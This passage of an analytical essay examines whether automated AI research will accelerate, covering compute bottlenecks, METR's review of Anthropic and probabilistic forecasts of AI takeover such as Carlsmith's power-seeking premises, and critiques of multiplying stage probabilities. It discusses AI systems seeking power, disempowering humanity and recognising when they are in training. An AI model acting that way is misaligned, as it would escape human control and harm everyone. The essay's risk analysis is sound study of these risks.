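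To estimate σ, they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek adjusted their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The data consist of 27 firm-year observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model to the data:

- The baseline version uses the raw amount of research compute. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6 percent more research compute per employee, so σ is about 2.6.
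- The alternative version counts near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of test runs on the scale of the company's current models that its research compute could pay for. Here σ is about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

So the baseline says that compute need not stop an explosion, and the alternative says that it probably would.

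Both results reflect the growth in these companies' spending on compute relative to wages. A unit of compute was getting cheaper, and spending a growing share on something that is getting cheaper is a sign of easy substitution, as in Jones and Tonetti's argument about computers. But the models were growing faster than compute was getting cheaper, so a test run on the scale of the latest model was becoming more expensive relative to a researcher. If companies spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting more expensive, they probably cannot do without it.

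The right version depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Raw compute is the better measure if researchers can keep learning from test runs of a fixed size. But if a useful test always has to be, say, a thousandth of the size of the latest model, each new generation requires more compute per test, and the alternative version is closer to the truth.

The data are too weak to decide this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The alternative version is meant to measure how companies trade experiments against staff, but this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent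 of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

Whitfill and Wu's own checks also leave the baseline looking less secure than the alternative:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
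| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the dividing line. The alternative estimate is never far above zero, though every version of it depends on the constant ratio.

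### Slow steps and how fast they disappear

The economist Benjamin Jones, who wrote the earlier model of automation with Aghion and Charles Jones, makes a broader argument for bottlenecks by applying Baumol's cost disease to research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), he argues in a 2025 paper that any steps in research that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit what AI can add to the production of ideas.

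Suppose a project takes ten months, six for analysis and four for an experiment. If AI does the analysis instantly, the project takes four months. Research is then 2.5 times as fast, and further improvements in AI analysis can't make it any faster. The argument applies more strongly to fields such as medicine, where a trial may have to run for years, than to AI research, where many experiments run on computers.

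*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows for bottlenecks and finds that growth can still explode if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. In the example above, suppose AI also halves the remaining slow work every year, so that the four months become two, then one. The slow work still sets the pace, but the pace doubles each year. Jones's argument describes the limit at a given level of automation, and Davidson and colleagues describe what happens as that level rises, so both can be right. Their forecasts would differ only if they disagreed about how quickly the slow steps will disappear, and some steps may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

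In Davidson and colleagues' model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. This is a striking result for so little automation outside software, but the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it can't be used to predict whether or when that will happen.

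*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research group Forethought, estimates the probability that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. This is a strongest-link argument, because one such loop would be enough. If the three were independent, the probability that at least one suffices would be over 96 percent. They are unlikely to be independent, since ideas might get harder to find in all three areas at once, but the probability can't be lower than 80 percent if the separate estimates are right. The loops can also combine to sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone.

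However, the loop with the best odds is the one that involves building factories. Forethought's numbers are therefore stronger evidence that progress will eventually accelerate than that it will accelerate within a year or two.

### Is the software loop already strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of what it would take for the software loop to sustain itself. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return to research effort of 1. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 is one point. By their estimate, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

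The actual gain seems to have been smaller. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index rose 16 points in between, so the gain would be about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is increasing.

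A different choice of inputs would reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and 9 percent is enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also supports a lower threshold, because it estimates that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which numbers the companies would have to publish to settle the matter.

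### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a more direct test. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in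 training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal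 models make them about 12 times as productive.

If these numbers are roughly right, experiments are already a partial bottleneck, since a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled overall progress. But the numbers are hard to reconcile with a very strict bottleneck. Suppose labour accounted for half the cost of research and compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. The formula that gave the value of free software then implies that unlimited AI labour would increase research effort by only 35 percent if σ were 0.3, and would double it if σ were 0.5. So for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, either σ must be at least about 0.5 or Anthropic must have sharply increased its compute for experiments.

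Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours more compute as the explanation. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone would make progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both would make it four times as fast. Allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because companies also use compute for experiments, not just for training final models. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic did face a compute bottleneck and overcame it by buying more compute, which it can keep doing only while it can get more money and chips.

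There is also some evidence about whether human work other than coding is the bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's note considers an extreme case in which researchers used to spend half their time coding and need coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their code output, because the other work would fill all their time. The eightfold increase is therefore evidence against such a strict bottleneck. But according to another comment on the note, people may simply be using faster coding to test many more ideas while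 finding good ones about as often as before.

The main weakness of the evidence on bottlenecks is that outsiders cannot check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's conclusion still deserves weight, because its staff saw the data and Anthropic did not pay them. It makes an imminent hard limit less likely, but a year without an obvious bottleneck does not rule out one appearing in the second year, or progress staying at twice the old rate.

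### What each answer means for growth and takeover

Someone who expects AI research to keep speeding itself up should expect machines to take over slow tasks faster than they have since 1950, and so should find Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation a poor central forecast. Growth might still be modest for some years if building factories and persuading customers takes time, though that could delay a takeover too. Someone with this view should also expect less time to prepare for a takeover. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden jumps in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place and could turn a small technical lead into a large gap in power between companies or countries.

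Someone who expects a shortage of compute to slow AI research should expect both the benefits and the dangers to arrive later. It would be inconsistent to dismiss explosive growth because chips are scarce and then warn of an AI that becomes overwhelmingly capable within a week on the chips it already has. A compute bottleneck would not make takeover impossible, since slower progress may eventually reach the same level, but it would give governments something to control. Tadepalli sees the importance of compute as a reason to favour rules that restrict it. Public opposition to data centres would also matter more. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

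AI research could also accelerate quickly while the wider economy changes little. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up AI research, so it could improve quickly at programming and mathematics while nursing and construction barely change. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, which is consistent with this possibility but does not establish it.

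On that view, someone can forecast modest growth and still fear AI-driven hacking, because hacking depends mostly on programming skill. Fear of a takeover needs a further argument, either that narrow capabilities are enough to gain lasting power or that they would soon lead to broader capabilities. Faster research does not by itself prove great danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

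## Takeover forecasts built as a chain of conditions

Faster AI research would produce capable systems sooner, but a takeover also requires that people build systems that end up seeking power, deploy them and fail to stop them. Several writers have estimated the probability of this whole sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, a method called stage decomposition.

The forecaster chooses an outcome, usually with a deadline, and lists conditions that together amount to it. The forecaster gives the first condition an ordinary probability, then estimates how likely the second is in a world where the first has already come true, and so on down the list. This gets harder as the list goes on, because the imagined worlds look less and less like the present one. Near the end of a takeover forecast, the forecaster has to judge what would happen next in a world where AI systems have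 already done enormous damage and nobody has stopped them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asks how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and that this will be an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He gives a probability for each of six premises.

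| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
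| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises describe a takeover, so Carlsmith's figures imply a 5.4 percent chance of one by 2070. The sixth is a judgement about how bad a takeover would be.

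The last column also shows why each probability has to be conditional. If each premise can be true only when all the earlier ones are, that column gives the unconditional probability of each premise. Someone who held exactly Carlsmith's beliefs but multiplied those unconditional probabilities would get about 0.003 percent, which is almost 2,000 times too low, because they would count the doubt about premise 1 six times.

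Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt each premise. Companies might get most work done with collections of specialised systems that never amount to a single planner, which would make premise 2 false. His 40 percent for premise 3 reflects uncertainty about alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. He expects complete alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before release.

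For premise 4, he expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. He still puts it at 65 percent because developers vary widely in how careful they are, and the less careful ones put pressure on the rest. He gives premise 5 only 40 percent because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than the end of human control.

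Carlsmith treats the result as rough. When he enters low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranges from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise.

As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises, whose probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent multiply to 4.6 percent. The shorter chain should give at least as high a figure as the longer one, since it requires fewer things to be true. Its figure is half a percentage point lower, but that gap is trivial next to his other uncertainties.

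In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He did not change the figures for the individual premises, so the chain in the report still multiplies to 5 percent. Doubling either of the 40 percent figures would bring the product above 10 percent.

AI progress since 2021 has removed much of the doubt about the first two premises. Companies are spending heavily on AI agents, and Anthropic's models already beat its own staff at some research decisions. If both premises are certain and the other four figures stay the same, the combined probability is 9.9 percent.

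### What the reviewers gave

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to review a draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published twelve of these reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), adding some of them later. The table below lists each reviewer's probability for premise 1, which is mostly about timing, separately from the product of their probabilities for the later premises. It leaves out one anonymous academic, who skipped a premise and gave a total below 0.001 percent.

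| Reviewer | Premise 1 | Later premises multiplied | Reviewer's overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 90% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 57% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 46% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 15% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 14% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 8% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 6% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 17% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2.5% | 2% |
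| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00003% | 0.00002% |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Even without Thorstad and the anonymous academic, the estimates run from 0.4 percent to over 77 percent. Half of the twelve reviewers gave 2 percent or less, and the other half gave 3.5 percent or more. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers for their comments, so their answers are not a survey of expert opinion, but they do show that careful readers of the same argument can reach very different estimates.

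Most reviewers' totals match the product of their answers, apart from rounding. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44 percent, but he gave 65 percent overall, partly because he worried that the method pushes estimates down. Soares shared that worry and also objected that survival, not catastrophe, requires many things to go right.

Some of the low totals depend heavily on timing. Wallace, a philosopher, gave only a 10 percent chance that the systems Carlsmith describes would be feasible by 2070, which looks much too low in late 2026. His answers on the later premises are more pessimistic than Carlsmith's, so if premise 1 were certain, his total would rise from about 2 percent to 17 percent. Garfinkel's would rise only to 1.4 percent, because he also thought it might be easy to train AI systems not to seek power. These reviewers might also change their answers on the later premises, since the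 world would have less time to prepare if such systems arrived early.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, nearly the same questions. Their median answers were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent, which multiply to 0.2 percent, but their median overall estimate was 1 percent. The two figures can differ without any mistake by the superforecasters, because the medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median for the whole.

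### Five chances to avoid disaster

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In a review of the book, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6 percent. He lists five things that could prevent it and gives each a probability, assuming that the others have failed. Catastrophe requires all five to fail:

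0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

The last three columns below recalculate this total, changing one stage at a time.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Probability that it does | Total if it never does | Total if 10 points less likely | Total if 10 points more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 8.6% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
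| Better alignment methods work where ordinary training fails | 70% | 8.6% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.3% |

The two alignment stages affect the total most, and by equal amounts. A change of 10 percentage points has the largest effect at the stages where failure is least likely, because it changes the probability of failure by the largest proportion. Bentham's Bulldog relies most on alignment, so his estimate would change most if he were wrong about it. If neither alignment stage could help, the total would be 29 percent.

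His case for ordinary training is that developers reward AI systems for behaving well, and the systems built so far have mostly turned out friendly. If that stopped working, he would expect better methods to come from experiments on weaker models, tools for inspecting a model's reasoning, and AI systems that help with the research. The alignment researcher Max Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, suggests merging these two possibilities into one stage because they are so similar.

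The case for expecting a shutdown is that an AI able to take over the world would have weaker predecessors, some of which would try something alarming and fail. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to the Chernobyl accident, after which countries turned away from nuclear power. For the last stage, he argues that designing a weapon capable of killing everyone might take experiments too large to hide. He first put the chance that the AI would be stopped at this stage at 30 percent, but lowered it to 20 after learning that an advanced model could probably run on a personal computer instead of in a data centre. This raises the total only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

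The estimate has no deadline, so it can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5 percent. Harms reports that Bentham's Bulldog meant the first stage to cover any time up to the very distant future. The estimate also covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog adds about 8 percent for AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so the chain accounts for less than a quarter of the total risk he sees.

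He also points out that someone who knew nothing about the stages and gave each a 50 percent chance would arrive at 3.1 percent. The number of stages therefore contributes as much to the low total as his optimism about particular stages does.

### Ten conditions for transformative AI

A chain of conditions can also be used to forecast capability instead of danger. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and they require it to exist at scale by 2043. They multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4 percent.

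| Condition | Probability given the earlier conditions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for transformative AGI | 60% | Partly tested, with rapid progress |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | Partly tested, best where computers can check the answers |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% | Partly tested, more promising than in 2023 |
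| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | Not yet met |
| Massive growth in chips and electricity | 46% | Under way, outcome open |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | None so far |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | None so far |

Events have tested the software conditions most. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used driving as evidence that the algorithms were still missing something, and doubted that AI drivers would match humans on cost and quality even by 2043. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and AI agents can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. This makes the 60 percent estimate look low for work on a computer, although the condition also covers physical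 work.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could learn many skills quickly, because those skills depend on slow feedback from the real world. A program can play millions of games of chess in a few hours, but it can't practise driving or running a business that fast. METR's finding about Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, where feedback tends to be easier to get, so it provides little evidence about the skills that worried them.

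The condition on running cost has the lowest probability, so revising it could raise the final estimate the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that hardware would improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. That leaves a thousandfold gap, which AI could close only if it needed much less computation than a brain. They were 80 percent confident that the computation AI needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of closing the gap is about 17 percent, close to their estimate of 16 percent. If the gap were only a hundredfold, the chance would be about 26 percent.

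Algorithms have improved faster than some forecasters assumed. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year. The actual figure was 200 percent. Over ten years, the assumed rate gives a 14-fold improvement and the actual rate gives about 59,000-fold. That forecast was about the cost of training AI, so the error does not directly apply to the cost of running it, but it makes a thousandfold gap seem easier to close.

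The hardware conditions are less settled. Even Bayesian Investor does not expect general-purpose robots until around the end of the decade. Chip production is growing quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and in October Epoch AI estimated that newly sold capacity doubles about every nine months. Electricity supply and local opposition to data centres may slow this growth. How much growth is enough depends on how much computation AGI needs, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered very uncertain.

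Any of the last five conditions can fail before 2043, but nobody can confirm until then that they held. Nothing has derailed AI progress yet. It has sped up since 2023, and chip sales have kept growing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the five conditions a 38 percent chance of all holding. If the risk of derailment were spread evenly over the period, getting through the first three and a half years would raise that to about 45 percent. The true increase is probably smaller, because they expected AGI's approach to make both war and heavy regulation more likely.

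If the three software conditions were certain and the other seven figures stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.4 to 10 percent. The published figure is therefore out of date to the extent that those conditions have become more likely, but the many hardware and political conditions would still keep the total fairly low.

However, the other seven figures might change. In the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum version of the essay, a defender of the estimate explained that its conditions assume only precursors of transformative AGI, such as better narrow AI or human-level AI that is still expensive. The defender said that experience with those precursors gave no reason to expect an explosion in how fast people can build chip factories and power plants. A critic replied that the precursors would speed up research and much other useful work for years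 before 2043. The evidence from Anthropic supports the critic on software research, but it does not show that anyone can build a factory faster.

A low probability of transformative AGI would not by itself make takeover unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish disasters in which AI does ordinary work in bulk from those in which a superintelligence does something exceptional once, such as designing a weapon that kills everyone. Their estimate covers only the first kind. An AI that needs to do something only once can be expensive to run and doesn't have to be good at most jobs. Carlsmith's first premise also requires only superhuman ability at some tasks that bring power, which is one reason his estimate of 65 percent by 2070 is compatible with their estimate of 0.4 percent by 2043.

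### Finding the disagreement and deciding where to act

These chains are more useful for comparing opinions than for producing a final number. Kokotajlo's final estimate is 65 percent and Thorstad's is 0.00002 percent, but they gave almost the same answer on when powerful AI will be feasible, so arguing about the pace of AI progress would do little to settle their disagreement. They differ most on premise 3, the difficulty of alignment, where Kokotajlo's probability is 750 times Thorstad's. On premise 5, whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, it is 190 times as high.

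The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about the last three premises, which is hard to see from the totals. The product of their probabilities for those premises is about 50 times lower than his, while their product for the first three is twice as high. New evidence that AI is advancing fast or is hard to align would therefore do little to narrow the disagreement, because the superforecasters had mostly accepted those points already. Evidence about whether people can contain a serious failure would do much more.

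Researchers can also use a chain to organise evidence without estimating the overall probability of a takeover. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises. One of these claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this claim without an overall estimate.

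Halving any factor in the chain halves the total risk, so the best place to act is wherever a given proportional reduction is easiest, which may not be the stage that looks most doubtful. In Bentham's Bulldog's chain, raising the chance of a shutdown after a near miss from 60 to 80 percent would halve the total to 1.3 percent. Making humanity harder to defeat would achieve the same only if it raised the chance that AI cannot win from 20 to 60 percent, which sounds much more difficult.

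This calculation assumes that the stage is a necessary condition, but not all of Carlsmith's premises are necessary. He notes, for example, that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. A policy that removed the incentives would still help, but by less than the chain implies.

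## What goes wrong when stage probabilities are multiplied

Forecasts that multiply probabilities along a chain of conditions often produce a small number, such as Carlsmith's 5 percent or Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent. Yudkowsky distrusts small numbers reached this way. He describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a writer lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them until the outcome looks improbable. He argues that forecasters who do this update too little on the earlier stages when they estimate the later ones, forget that the outcome may not need every stage, and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

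### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is an election forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. The *Multiple stage fallacy* entry on Arbital, an explainer site, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of surviving each one, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent.

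By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put his chances at about 75 percent. He won the nomination.

The win alone does not show that 2 percent was a bad estimate, because events with a 2 percent chance happen one time in 50. The criticism is of the 25 percent, which implied that a Trump who had survived four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each of the last two. People who had watched him survive those four did not believe that. The comparison is slightly unfair to Silver, though, because the bettors could see the polls and the state of the race in March, whereas Silver had to average over every way Trump might have got that far, including some in which he was barely ahead.

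Silver later published his own account of the mistake. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that the percentages were Silver's "subjective odds" and did not come from a statistical model. Silver thought there was too little history to build one, since the current nomination process dates only from 1972. In early January he still gave Trump only 12 or 13 percent. Four stages remained, and a 50 percent chance at each would have given 6 percent, so Silver had taken only limited account of Trump's survival.

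Silver also decided that he should have started at 10 to 12 percent, according to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, doubted that Silver would have revised the figure if Trump had lost. The revision requires only a modest change to each stage. Six stages at 70 percent give 12 percent, about seven times the total for six stages at 50 percent, and few people could reliably tell a 50 percent stage from a 70 percent one in an election like that.

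### Learning too little from the earlier stages

A forecaster estimating Trump's chances at stage five has to imagine that he has already won the first four. It is easy to imagine instead that he would be the same candidate in spring 2016 as he was in August 2015. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule tend to break it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

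The outcomes of Silver's stages probably had a common cause. *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, a post on Wang's site, describes how commitment to "The Party Decides", a theory that party insiders largely choose the nominee, made it hard for analysts to accept the polls. If the theory was right, Trump would struggle at every stage, and if it was wrong, he might be popular enough to pass them all. Each stage he passed was therefore evidence about the later ones. The contest's rules also linked the stages. By January 2016, according to *Did data journalism lose*, another post on the site, Trump had lasted long enough for the Republican rules to favour him.

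A simple example shows how much a common cause can matter. Suppose an outcome needs six stages, and the forecaster does not know whether the world is favourable. In half of the possible worlds, each stage succeeds with probability 0.9. In the other half, each succeeds with probability 0.1. Viewed from the start, every stage has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 percent. But the true probability of passing all six is

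0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.27,

which is 17 times as high. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Stage | Chance that the world is favourable, given the earlier successes | Chance of passing this stage, given the earlier successes | Correct product so far | Product using 0.5 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 37% | 13% |
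| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 90% | 27% | 1.6% |

A single success is nine times as likely in a favourable world as in an unfavourable one, so it raises the chance that the world is favourable from 50 to 90 percent. Each remaining stage is then nearly as likely to succeed as it would be in a world known to be favourable. A forecaster who understands this but sets the probability of each later stage only halfway between 0.5 and the correct figure gets an overall probability of 8 percent, less than a third of the right answer.

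Engineers have met the same problem. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The plant had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but their electrical cables were not kept apart, and the fire damaged all five systems. If each system had been given a 1 in 100 chance of failing, multiplying would have put the chance of losing all five at 1 in 10 billion.

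The stages of a takeover forecast can share a common cause of this kind. Suppose an AI company has missed three dangerous flaws in its models and fixed each one only after it caused trouble. A forecaster should then expect the company to miss a fourth, because it is probably careless or the flaws are hard to find.

One stage can also make a later one less likely. An AI that does a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting, which would make a complete takeover less likely. Ignoring that reaction would make the forecast too high. Ignoring links between stages therefore makes a forecast too low only if common causes outweigh reactions like this one.

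### Do Carlsmith's reviewers share a common cause?

The reviews of Carlsmith's report are slight evidence that one general outlook can influence a person's estimates for many stages. His six premises form 15 pairs, and in 13 of them, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the other a higher probability. If each correlation were independently as likely to be positive as negative, at least 13 of the 15 would be positive only 0.4 percent of the time.

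That percentage makes the evidence look stronger than it is. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and the calculation leaves out one of them. It also splits Nate Soares's combined figures evenly across several premises, which makes his answers more alike than separate answers might have been. The 15 correlations are not independent, because they reuse the same six sets of answers.

People who give one stage a high probability may also give the others high probabilities, but that doesn't mean the stages themselves are linked. An optimist and a pessimist can disagree about every premise even if each conditions correctly on the earlier ones.

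The pattern still matters to a reviewer who gives low probabilities. For example, someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly has a reason to think both that alignment will be hard and that a failure would quickly get out of control. If the reviewer imagines being wrong about alignment, one likely explanation is that the people who expected sudden jumps were right. The reviewer should then move towards those people's answers on the later premises too, even without fully understanding their reasons.

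Correlated answers also distort group forecasts. If one person gives each of the six stages a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1, the average of their totals is 27 percent, but multiplying their average answers gives 1.6 percent. This may partly explain why the superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2 percent although their median overall estimate was 1 percent.

### Ways past a stage

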